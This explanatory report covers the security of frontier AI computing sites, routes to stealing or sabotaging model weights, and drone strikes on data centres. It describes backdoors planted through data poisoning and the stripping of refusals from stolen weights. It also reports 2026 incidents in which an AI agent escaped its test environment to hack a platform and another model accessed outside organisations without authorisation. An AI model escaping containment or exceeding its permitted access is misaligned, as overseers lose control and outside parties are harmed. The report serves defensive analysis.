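# Security of the largest AI computing sites, and whether public research institutions can safely host dangerous models

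## What the largest AI sites contain and what it means to host a dangerous model

A few companies train the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, at very large computing sites. Each site is a building or campus full of specialised chips. Its main product is a computer file containing the model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone who copies this file can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. If a model could help someone mount a large cyberattack or make a biological weapon, the site's security is a matter of public safety.

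Several governments want a public laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European particle physics centre, so that research on frontier models does not depend on a few private firms. Experts disagree about whether such a laboratory could be secure, because an open, multinational institution brings in many people from different countries, while protecting a model's weights from the strongest attackers depends on keeping almost everyone away from them.

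### Inside a training site

The basic component is the accelerator, a chip that performs huge numbers of simple multiplications in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), though Google and Amazon design their own accelerators. According to Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter*, each rack (a cabinet of servers) at the company's Fairwater site in Wisconsin holds 72 GPUs, connected so closely that the rack works as one giant accelerator with 14 terabytes of shared memory. Links of 800 gigabits a second connect the racks to each other. The building has two storeys so that racks can also connect to others above and below them, which shortens the cables and reduces delay.

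The wiring is dense because every GPU must share its results with all the others during training. Each one processes a slice of the training data, and after sharing results they all update the model at the same time. If any part of this is slow, the rest of the GPUs sit idle, as Microsoft technology chief Mark Russinovich explains in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. An ordinary cloud site runs millions of separate programs for separate customers, while a training site may run one job for weeks, and a fault in one part of the site can stop it.

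Engineers therefore save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals so the run can resume after a fault. Checkpoints matter for security because the late ones are nearly as good as the finished model, and there may be many of them. They also move between sites. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* lists checkpoint replication among the uses of Microsoft's private long-distance network, which links the Wisconsin site to a sister site in Atlanta.

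Storage at Wisconsin is as long as five football fields and holds exabytes of data (an exabyte is a million terabytes). RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, estimates that the weights of a frontier model take up only terabytes, so the most valuable thing on the site is a tiny part of what is stored there. A two-terabyte model would fit in the memory of a single rack or on a pocket-sized drive, and it would cross one of those 800-gigabit links in about twenty seconds.

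The rest of the site supplies power and removes heat. At the Wisconsin site, pipes carry cold liquid into the servers and hot liquid out to a bank of 172 large fans. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, is cooled with outside air instead. At Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, the owner wanted electricity sooner than the grid could supply it, so it put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. Outsiders can measure these sites because the turbines, chillers and substations are outdoors.

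### How large the largest sites are

Epoch AI, a research group, tracks 99 AI sites from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Because chips differ so much, it converts them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. These were its three largest sites in late 2026:

| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | H100-equivalents | Power for computing | Estimated cost |
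|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | $35.8 billion (in August, at 946 MW) |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | $31.2 billion |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | $39.3 billion |

For scale, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The order of the three sites means little. Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that about 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and errors of that size could easily change the order. The cost figures are even rougher. They come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, *AI data centers updates* (for Abilene) and *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, and all three work out at about $38 billion per gigawatt. They look like power estimates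 multiplied by a standard rate, not figures from the companies' accounts.

Raw chip counts are harder to compare. SpaceX's stock market filing accounts for at least 440,000 Nvidia processors at Colossus 2 by June 2026, and Abilene has 302,400 Nvidia B300 chips, among others. Amazon said in October 2025 that about 500,000 of its own Trainium2 chips were running at New Carlisle, but Epoch AI rates those as equivalent to only 300,000 H100s. The site's capacity has since nearly tripled.

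The computing capacity of the largest AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. In September 2024 it was 100,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the size the European Union has in mind for its publicly supported "AI gigafactories". Colossus 2 now has almost fifteen times that capacity.

### What a thief would want

RAND concentrates on the weights, mainly because of costs. Someone who wants to reproduce a frontier model needs the chips, the training data and the know-how. Published estimates put the cost of training two older models, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, at $78 million and nearly $200 million. Someone who has stolen the weights needs only the model's architecture (the structure into which the weights fit), which they might be able to work out from the weights themselves, and enough computing to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand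 tokens (about 750 words). These prices are old, but the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it matters more than the exact figures, and it favours anyone who lacks a large site. A stolen copy can run on a much smaller site than Colossus 2. Huawei's site at Horinger in China, for instance, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate, less than 6% of what Colossus 2 has.

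A site also holds training methods, source code and data. RAND leaves these aside partly because they are hard to protect. An architecture is small enough to leave the building "in the mind of an engineer", many staff need to know it, and much training data comes from public sources. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protection against the strongest attackers, covers research and software that would let a rival build a comparable model. It also covers a model's inputs, which an attacker could poison, and its outputs, which an attacker could use to train an imitation. The right scope depends on the likely thief. A criminal group with few chips gains most from finished weights, but a state with large sites of its own may gain more from the methods, because weights become outdated within months while methods carry over to the next model.

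Stealing a model's weights, unlike stealing most hazardous material, leaves the original in place. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, call trained models non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of a copy takes nothing away from anyone else's, and contrast them with chips, which are physical objects that an owner can withhold. A facility can discover that enriched uranium is missing by weighing its stock, but copying a model file doesn't change it, so its keeper may learn of the theft only from network logs or the news, if at all. The theft also can't be undone. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta's language model in 2023 and one of Mistral's in 2024.

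A stolen copy of a model is also more dangerous than the version its developer sells. The developer filters out suspicious requests and monitors use, which may lead it to close an account. A thief can run the model without these safeguards. The developer also trains the model to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals by training the model further on examples in which it complies. This takes far less data and computing than the original training.

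A model file's size is its only property that helps the defender. A file of several terabytes is slow to send over a restricted connection and easy to notice in the traffic, unlike a password or a page of source code.

### What makes a model dangerous

For security purposes, a dangerous model is one whose theft or misuse could cause large-scale harm. The danger depends on how much the model adds to what its holder could already do.

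Cyberattack is the clearest case. In RAND's analysis, the leading state hackers differ from other hackers partly in their access to large numbers of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maker and the security community. A model that reliably finds such flaws gives a criminal group a capability that used to require a state. The harm can also compound, because the thief can use the stolen model to attack the next site. Would-be biological attackers usually lack expertise, and a model that can correct a novice's laboratory mistakes stands in for the specialist the novice could not recruit. Biological harm is also harder to undo. A software maker can patch a flaw within days, but there is no equivalent fix for a population's vulnerability to disease.

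Thiergart and colleagues' primary case for the highest level of protection is a laboratory close to a third capability, automating AI research itself. They cite OpenAI, which expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and the head of Anthropic, who has said that AI may be one or two years from building its own next generation. Whoever stole such a model could use it to develop better ones faster, but only with enough chips, which suggests that the likely thieves are states.

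It is difficult to decide which models count as dangerous. Under the draft standard, each organisation sets its own capability thresholds, and a model that exceeds them needs the full protection. In 2024 RAND called the assessment of large-scale risk "a nascent field" and suggested that strong protection might apply by default to models that look risky but haven't been assessed. A training site has to go further, and needs security that matches the most dangerous model it might produce. Capabilities emerge during training, so a checkpoint can be dangerous before anyone has tested it, and a site cannot build thick walls and vet its staff in the middle of a run.

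Guarding a copy of a model's weights to keep them secret is pointless once the developer has published them, as some developers do.

### Training, hosting and querying

An institution can stand in three different relations to a model, and arguments about public laboratories often run them together.

Training is the most demanding activity to host because it needs a giant site, it produces dozens of checkpoints, and researchers often want to inspect and change the run.

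Hosting a model means keeping its weights on one's own machines. A host needs only enough chips to run the model, possibly a few racks, but it has nearly the whole burden of preventing theft, because a copy stolen from a small host is as useful to the thief as one stolen from the developer. RAND treats the case where another organisation runs the model independently as a separate setting, "on-premises deployment". The company that hosts a model can also be different from the one that sells it. Anthropic uses chips at Colossus 2 that belong to SpaceXAI, a competitor, and whenever an Anthropic model runs there, its weights are in SpaceXAI's building.

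Querying means sending requests to a model that someone else hosts, usually over the internet, without holding its weights. The host can log each request, refuse it or cut the user off. The remaining risks are that the model gives harmful answers and that users gradually collect its outputs to train an imitation.

Plenty of useful research, including most tests of what a model can do, requires only querying the model, but some requires direct access to its weights. Thiergart and colleagues include training, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of the computations inside a model) in the second group. They would confine all such work to a "weight enclave", the isolated part of a protected network where the weights are in use. A public laboratory that wants to study the computations inside a dangerous model must therefore host the model or send its researchers to work in another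 organization's enclave.

### The five security levels

RAND's scale, which runs from SL1 to SL5, is now the common way to describe how well a site protects its model weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined each level by the kind of attacker that a system at that level should stop.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Examples |
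|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular |
| SL2 | Professionals making an opportunistic, moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on a low-priority job |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups, with operations of a kind that top states can run over 100 times a year |
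| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 experts, years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion |

Thiergart and colleagues put the SL5 attacker's budget at $1 billion, less than 3% of the estimated cost of the New Carlisle site.

The scale covers insiders, people with authorised access who abuse it, only from SL3 up. SL2 does not try to stop them, and RAND considers them among the biggest risks to a system at that level. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attacker, but only that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most of the operations it faces. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that AI companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The task force behind the 2026 draft wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able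 to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

The scale does not specify which level a given model needs. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed about SL4 and SL5. At one extreme, some believed the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker; at the other, some believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

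## How a model can be stolen, tampered with or misused

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 report that set out the five security levels, describes 38 routes by which an attacker could get closer to a model's weights. Real attackers have already used the vast majority of them. RAND included a few others because several experts said such attacks had happened in secret, or because most of the experts who commented thought a new kind of attack was likely.

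### The routes to the weights

| Group | Routes | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Makes the site's computers carry out the attacker's commands, usually through a software flaw |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Gets hold of a real user's password or access key and logs in as that user |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaks the system that checks who may enter, for example through a weakness in its encryption |
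| Bypassing access control | 3 | Avoids the check, for example by finding a badly configured server or a less protected copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploits flaws in machine-learning software, or reconstructs or imitates the model from its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reaches an isolated network, taps a line or reads the signals that equipment gives off |
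| Physical access | 7 | Gets to the machines in person, by anything from planting a small device to a military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Attacks a company whose software, equipment or services the site uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, blackmails or plants an employee, or puts pressure on the whole organisation |

A real theft combines several of these steps. The groups have little in common, so strong protection against one does not protect a site from the other eight. RAND considered only theft, so its list includes a military takeover but not a drone or missile strike meant to destroy the site.

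### Which attackers can manage which routes

RAND asked its experts how likely an attacker was to succeed by each route in a single operation against an average technology company with only basic protection. It used the same five classes of attacker as the security levels, with rough resources for each. An amateur is one person with a few days and $1,000, and a professional has a few weeks and $10,000. A crime group has ten people, several months and $1 million. An ordinary state operation has a hundred people, a year and $10 million, and a top-priority state operation is the thousand-person, billion-dollar effort that defines SL5. Insiders share a class with crime groups. They have much less money and skill but much better access, and RAND judged that defending against either takes about the same investment.

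| Route | Amateur | Professional | Crime group or insider | Ordinary state operation | Top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking an employee | 40–60% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Attacking software that nobody has updated | 40–60% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Finding and using a zero-day | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
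| Tampering with machine-learning software at its source | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Finding a less protected copy | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Bribing an employee | up to 20% | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Getting a recruit hired | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |
| Reaching an air-gapped network | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
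| Reading leaked emissions and similar signals | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |
| Armed break-in | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

RAND estimates that amateurs have less than a 60% chance of success on every one of the 38 routes. Professionals have a 60% chance or better on two routes, crime groups and insiders on 13, ordinary state operations on 18, and top-priority state operations on 29. The two largest increases, of 11 routes each, come when the attacker has a million dollars or a staff pass, and when a powerful state makes the theft a top priority.

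An attack counts as a success here if it gets the attacker one useful step closer to the weights, even if the attacker doesn't obtain them. RAND assumes that the target is weakly protected, except where the route consists of beating a particular defence, such as an air gap, in which case it assumes that defence is in place. The figures are also rough averages of expert opinion. The experts mostly agreed about digital attacks and weaker attackers, but their answers varied widely on human sources, suppliers, break-ins and leaked signals, which are the routes that matter most once a site has good computer security.

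RAND warns that its estimates may be too low. Many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the best-funded state attacks they knew of never became public. Cost is also a poor guide, because a way into a common web browser might cost $500,000 to develop, but a state that already has one can reuse it for far less. The estimates also date from 2024, before AI models broke into companies on their own in 2026.

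### Three thefts, from entry to loss

A theft can start with a message that seems to come from the company's support desk and gets an employee to type a password into a copy of the login page. Many companies also ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone. Slightly more advanced tricks get past the most common versions of this second check, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up report on training methods (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

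The thief can now log in as an ordinary employee, but ordinary employees in a well-run company cannot read the weights, so the thief looks for an account with more access. Programmers often leave passwords and access keys in their code. About 5.5 of every 1,000 changes they upload to GitHub, a large code-sharing site, contain one. Each may open another system, until the thief reaches the weights or a forgotten copy that someone made for an experiment. The thief must then send several terabytes out unnoticed, which is the site's best and last chance to stop the theft.

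A recruited employee skips most of these steps. The recruiter looks for someone with access who needs money, has something to hide or shares a cause. That person already has a pass and an account, and may know what the monitoring covers. Instead of copying the file, the employee may only have to leave a rigged USB cable where a colleague will use it. In an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, pointed out that anyone can buy a USB cable for $180 with a hidden device that lets an outsider control the computer.

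Nevo also calculated how likely a leak is even when a developer trusts its staff. If 50 people can read the weights and the developer is 98% sure that each one will not leak them, the chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, assuming they act independently. To raise that chance to 90%, the developer would have to be 99.8% sure of each person, or 99.98% sure if 500 people had access. The 98% figure is illustrative, but Nevo doubts that any laboratory head knows 50 employees even that well. Reducing the number of people who can read the weights is much easier than becoming that certain about each of them.

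An attacker who goes through a supplier may never approach the site directly. Nevo's example is the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019 and which experts attribute to a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service. SolarWinds sold software to many large organisations. The attackers broke into its update system and added a backdoor, which 18,000 organisations installed with a routine update. The attackers then singled out more than 200 of them, including Microsoft, the Pentagon, NATO and the European Parliament. The backdoor stayed inactive in each network for about two weeks before contacting the attackers, and a person directed every theft manually. The attackers had access for about 14 months before anyone caught them.

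AI developers are especially exposed to this kind of attack. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that machine-learning software is "shockingly insecure", partly because companies are rushing. Outside experts seldom audit the software built into GPUs, and the programs that run and monitor training rely on huge numbers of third-party components.

### Why methods leak more easily than weights

A thief who wants to build models, not just run one, will look for the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights. They consulted 20 experts, mainly around a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and listed 44 ways to obtain these insights. Thirty-eight come from the earlier report on weights. Five of the six new ones involve watching people or talking to them: former employees, drawing out information in conversation,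 surveillance from outside the building, surveillance inside it, and looking over someone's shoulder. The sixth is poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks secrets.

From SL2 upwards, a company keeps weights on servers and off laptops, which alone rules out many attacks. It can't confine a method to one guarded server, because the method is in code, design documents, chat messages, slides and the heads of everyone who works with it. A method may also be simple enough to explain briefly. Participants in the workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which is central to nearly all current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The most valuable methods are not always the most complicated, so a company can't rely on complexity to protect them.

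Even amateurs have a realistic chance of stealing methods. The experts thought that the weakest attackers could use exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees, simple deception and tampered open-source software, all of which depend more on the victim's carelessness than on the attacker's skill. They worried most about human sources, including employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference. An AI coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may also show a restricted method to someone not allowed to see it. These ratings are rougher than those for weights because the experts answered yes or no for each route and the researchers converted the totals into a five-point scale.

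A thief with the chips, data and engineers to apply a stolen method can save a great deal of computing. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who steals methods two years ahead of their own needs about an eighth of the computing to reach the same performance.

A public laboratory could avoid part of this problem by publishing most of its methods, because published methods don't need guarding. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which methods a developer should keep secret. A laboratory that publishes nearly everything would find it hard to keep one technique secret, such as one that makes a model much better at designing pathogens, because the researchers who know it also regularly explain their other results to outsiders.

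### Sabotage that leaves the weights in place

A saboteur wants the developer to keep the model and trust it. The size of the weights slows down theft but doesn't hinder sabotage, because nothing large has to leave the site and the harmful part may be only a few kilobytes.

Poisoning the training data requires the least access. Developers train frontier models partly on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can publish documents in which a rare phrase is always followed by a certain kind of text, such as code with a particular flaw, and the model may learn the pairing. It then works normally until someone uses the phrase. Testers who don't know the phrase are unlikely to use it by chance, so a model with this kind of hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, can pass its safety tests.

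Someone who can write to the site's storage or change its training software can alter the model directly, for example by swapping a checkpoint for a version with some extra training. Engineers can guard a finished model by computing a digital fingerprint of the file when training ends, keeping it somewhere safe and checking it before each use, which takes little computing. This works less well during training, because the weights are supposed to keep changing and nobody knows in advance what they should be. A fingerprint can show that a checkpoint hasn't changed since it was saved, but not that it was sound when saved. Engineers can also repeat part of the run and compare the results, but that takes extra computing, and runs on many thousands of chips often don't repeat exactly.

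RAND left data poisoning out of its catalogue because poisoning is less likely to be part of a theft, so it doesn't estimate which attackers could do it. RAND's closest estimate is for tampering with machine-learning software at its source, where it gives crime groups a 60–80% chance of success and states more than 80%. An attacker who can plant code that copies a model may well be able to plant code that changes it. Hackers who broke into Google gained the ability to alter its source code, according to a 2010 press report that RAND cites.

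Attackers can also use sabotage to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an attacker might poison training data so that the finished model collects a company's methods and sends them out when it receives a signal. The model would then serve the same purpose as an employee recruited to spy, on every system where the company uses it.

Tampering with a shared public model could spread damage as the SolarWinds update did. Every ministry, university and company that used the model would get the same hidden behaviour from an institution it had good reason to trust.

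### Misuse by people with permission

Someone to whom the institution has given access can misuse a model without breaking in. Suppose a visiting biologist has approval to test whether a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. To run the test, the biologist asks the model what an attacker would ask. A commercial developer can block such requests, but a laboratory that studies dangerous capabilities has to allow them, and its logs will look much the same whether or not the visitor is honest. Limits on how much data can leave the site would not stop a dishonest visitor from leaving with a page or two of corrected instructions, perhaps only memorised.

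A member government has greater resources, and it may have a legal right to use the model. The same results serve both defence and attack. If a model finds flaws in the software that runs power grids, members can repair their own grids, but any of them can also use the flaws to break into someone else's. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that a Chinese regulation already requires any researcher or organisation with a presence in China to report the flaws it finds to the government, which passes them to its own hackers. Western governments also run large cyber programmes. RAND cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. A public laboratory's charter can forbid weapons work and spying, but its staff cannot see what a government does with a list of flaws after the list leaves the laboratory.

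The host country's government has the most power over a site because it controls the police, the courts and the telephone network. Most of RAND's analysis assumes a foreign state that works in secret, but RAND also warns that an organisation will find it much harder to protect its weights in a country whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. Its catalogue includes two routes that need no break-in: pressure on the organisation as a whole, and access that the organisation itself approves. RAND gives a top-priority state operation more than an 80% chance of succeeding by each route, and a member government would have approved access from the first day.

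### What a multinational staff changes

Nevo's arithmetic implies that a laboratory's risk depends heavily on how many people have access, and visitors raise that number quickly. A laboratory with 200 permanent staff and 100 visitors who change every year will have given 700 people access after five years. Most of the visitors will have gone home by then with what they learned, to countries where the laboratory cannot monitor them. If one of them stole something, prosecutors would need help from a government that may have ordered the theft.

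International recruitment also makes some routes easier. RAND estimates that an ordinary state operation has only about an even chance of getting a recruit hired, but a member government that may nominate staff can send one directly. A foreign state can threaten an employee's relatives in their home country, where the host country's police cannot protect them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that researchers' culture of openness makes them easier to deceive with requests that look like professional interest, and that conferences give spies natural opportunities to make such requests. Companies face this risk too, but a laboratory that exists for collaboration will receive many more of these requests, and its staff will want to agree to most of them.

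Nationality is a poor guide to who will steal, because bribery, blackmail and political conviction work on a country's own citizens too. If each person with access has a 98% chance of not leaking the weights, an international laboratory where 20 people can read them has a 67% chance of no leak, compared with 36% for a single-nation company where 50 can. A member state also has less reason to steal the model, since it may already use it, unless it wants to do something the charter forbids. In that case it would gain a great deal from a private copy.

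### Known thefts

The best documented theft from an AI developer involved documents about technology, not model weights. Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* reports that Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's systems between May 2022 and April 2023, and that prosecutors said it went to his personal account on Google's cloud service. The documents concerned AI chip technology, and Ding wanted them for a startup in China. On 29 January 2026, a San Francisco jury took three hours to convict him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

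In August 2026 the judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions and upheld the rest. The judge wrote that the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and did not prove that Ding had intentionally worked with the Chinese government (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing the remaining convictions (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

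The judge's description is worrying for anyone who runs such a site, because a disorganised thief kept taking documents for most of a year from a company with far more security expertise than a new public laboratory would have.

Other known cases also relied more on ordinary access than on skilled hacking. In 2022 a group called Lapsus$ stole source code from Microsoft using access that the company called "limited". RAND counts two leaks of model weights, Meta's in 2023 and Mistral's in 2024. Both started with people outside the developer who had received the model with permission. Meta had given its model to approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer. These two leaks are the closest precedents for a laboratory with visiting users. The public record probably understates how skilled thieves are, since the skilled ones are less likely to appear in it.

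### When the model is the intruder

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself) escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In a separate incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. A host therefore has to contain a dangerous model as well as protect it from intruders, so its security staff must also monitor what the model sends out.

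The European Commission responded through its AI Office, which has had the power to enforce the EU's AI Act on such models since August 2026. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office had sent both companies requests for information. The office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, and it asked about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

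Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. Some argue that its research exemption covers tests of this kind. If they are right, the exemption would matter even more for a public laboratory than for the two companies, because nearly everything such a laboratory does is research. The Act might not cover its most dangerous experiments, and the laboratory's founding governments would have to write the rules for containing a model themselves.

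## Physical attacks on data centres

Armed forces attacked commercial data centres in two wars in 2026. Iranian drones struck Amazon's sites in the Gulf in March and April, and Ukrainian drones struck three sites belonging to Yandex, Russia's leading internet company, in October. These sites were small by the standards of frontier AI. The three Yandex sites have a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 draws for computing. But they need the same kinds of power and cooling equipment as the largest AI sites, so the attacks are good evidence of what a few drones can do to a large AI site.

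### The strikes of 2026

Most of the information about the damage comes from Amazon's and Yandex's own statements, reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) and *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026).

| Owner and place | Date | What the drones hit | What stopped | Repair | Data lost for good |
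|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, United Arab Emirates | 1–2 March | Two sites, both directly | Two of the region's three zones | Unfinished in mid-September | Everything stored only in one of those zones |
| Amazon, Bahrain | Early March and April | The area close to one site; a second zone failed in April | The whole region | Unfinished in mid-September; next update due in early 2027 | Everything stored only in Bahrain |
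| Yandex, Russia | 8, 9 and 11 October | Sites in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir | Two whole sites and part of the third | Key services back by the end of October; new equipment could take six months | 2.84% of cloud customers' data |

The first site in the Emirates caught fire on the afternoon of 1 March. The fire brigade cut off the mains supply and the generators while it fought the fire, according to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. Backup generators protect a site against a blackout, but not if firefighters have to switch them off. By the next morning a second zone had also lost power, as MEED's *Amazon data centre hit highlights sector vulnerabilities* (2026) reported. Water from the firefighting then did further damage. In Bahrain, a drone affected a site without hitting the building.

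Amazon divides each region into availability zones, or separate groups of data centres, so that customers can keep copies of their data in more than one. This works well against accidents, which are mostly independent between zones. If each of two zones fails on one day in a thousand, both should fail together on only one day in a million. That calculation doesn't hold for attacks, because an enemy can choose to hit both zones. In Bahrain the damage spread over several zones, and Amazon admitted that it exceeded what the company had designed its services to withstand (Tangermann, 2026, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*). In the Emirates the third zone kept running at first, but some of its services depended on the two damaged zones and were affected too (Amazon's account, quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*).

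In Russia the strikes disrupted taxis, payments and email. People also had trouble using glucose monitoring services for diabetics, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). Yandex's key services returned at the end of October, according to Karpenko's *"Яндекс" восстановил доступ к 99,55% данных на "Диске"* (2026). By 2 December the company had restored access to 99.99% of the files on its consumer storage service, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). But it could not recover 2.84% of its business customers' data, which may amount to 100,000 terabytes, according to an estimate in Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026).

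Accounts conflict over whether Ukraine's strikes damaged Yandex's three AI supercomputers, all of which were at the sites hit. In mid-October, computing specialists thought that soot had probably reached the machines' electronics through cooling systems that draw in outside air. Cleaning them could take months and replacing their Nvidia chips could take years, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). Eleven days later, Yandex said that none of the three was damaged and that it was installing them at new sites (Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026)). The specialists were judging from a distance, and Yandex has customers and shareholders to reassure. Even if Yandex is right, the machines could not train anything while being moved. The warning about soot also applies to other sites that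 use outside air, such as Amazon's at New Carlisle.

### Why a large site is exposed

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* says data centres are vulnerable to attack because they are large, they cannot move, and their systems depend on each other. An average data centre covers about 100,000 square feet, roughly one and a half football pitches. The UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi was originally planned to cover ten square miles.

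Nobody can hide a building of this size from satellites. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of what they claimed was the construction site of Stargate UAE, the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus. The location was not public, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops (The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026)).

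An attacker can disable a data centre's chips by damaging the equipment that powers or cools them. Electricity usually reaches a site through a substation, where transformers lower its voltage, and then passes through switches and batteries to the racks. Pumps, chillers and fans carry the heat away. If any of these stages fails completely, the chips that depend on it have to shut down. Much of the equipment stands outdoors with little around it, and large transformers contain flammable oil. A site with its own gas turbines, like Colossus 2, relies less on the grid, but the turbines are outdoors too.

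Transformers can also take the longest to replace. In 2024 the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the wait for a large one at 80 to 210 weeks (about one and a half to four years). Servers can usually be replaced sooner. An industry source quoted in The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) expected deliveries to Yandex to take up to six months. Russia is a special case for the most advanced chips because US export controls stop it from buying them openly.

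Money doesn't remove these delays. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*), but it was still replacing equipment in the Gulf after six months. A delay of that length matters in AI because the capacity of the largest site grows by about 80% in six months at the recent rate.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

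If a few drones can close a data centre for months, a state could threaten to use them against a rival's AI project. Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) built a strategy on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a year before the strikes.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if a country tried to build AI far more capable than people, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The country might use the AI to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it, and either outcome would threaten its rivals' survival. If every major power expects sabotage, none of them can count on winning a race for dominance, so they all have a reason not to start one. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine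 of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the situation between the leading AI powers.

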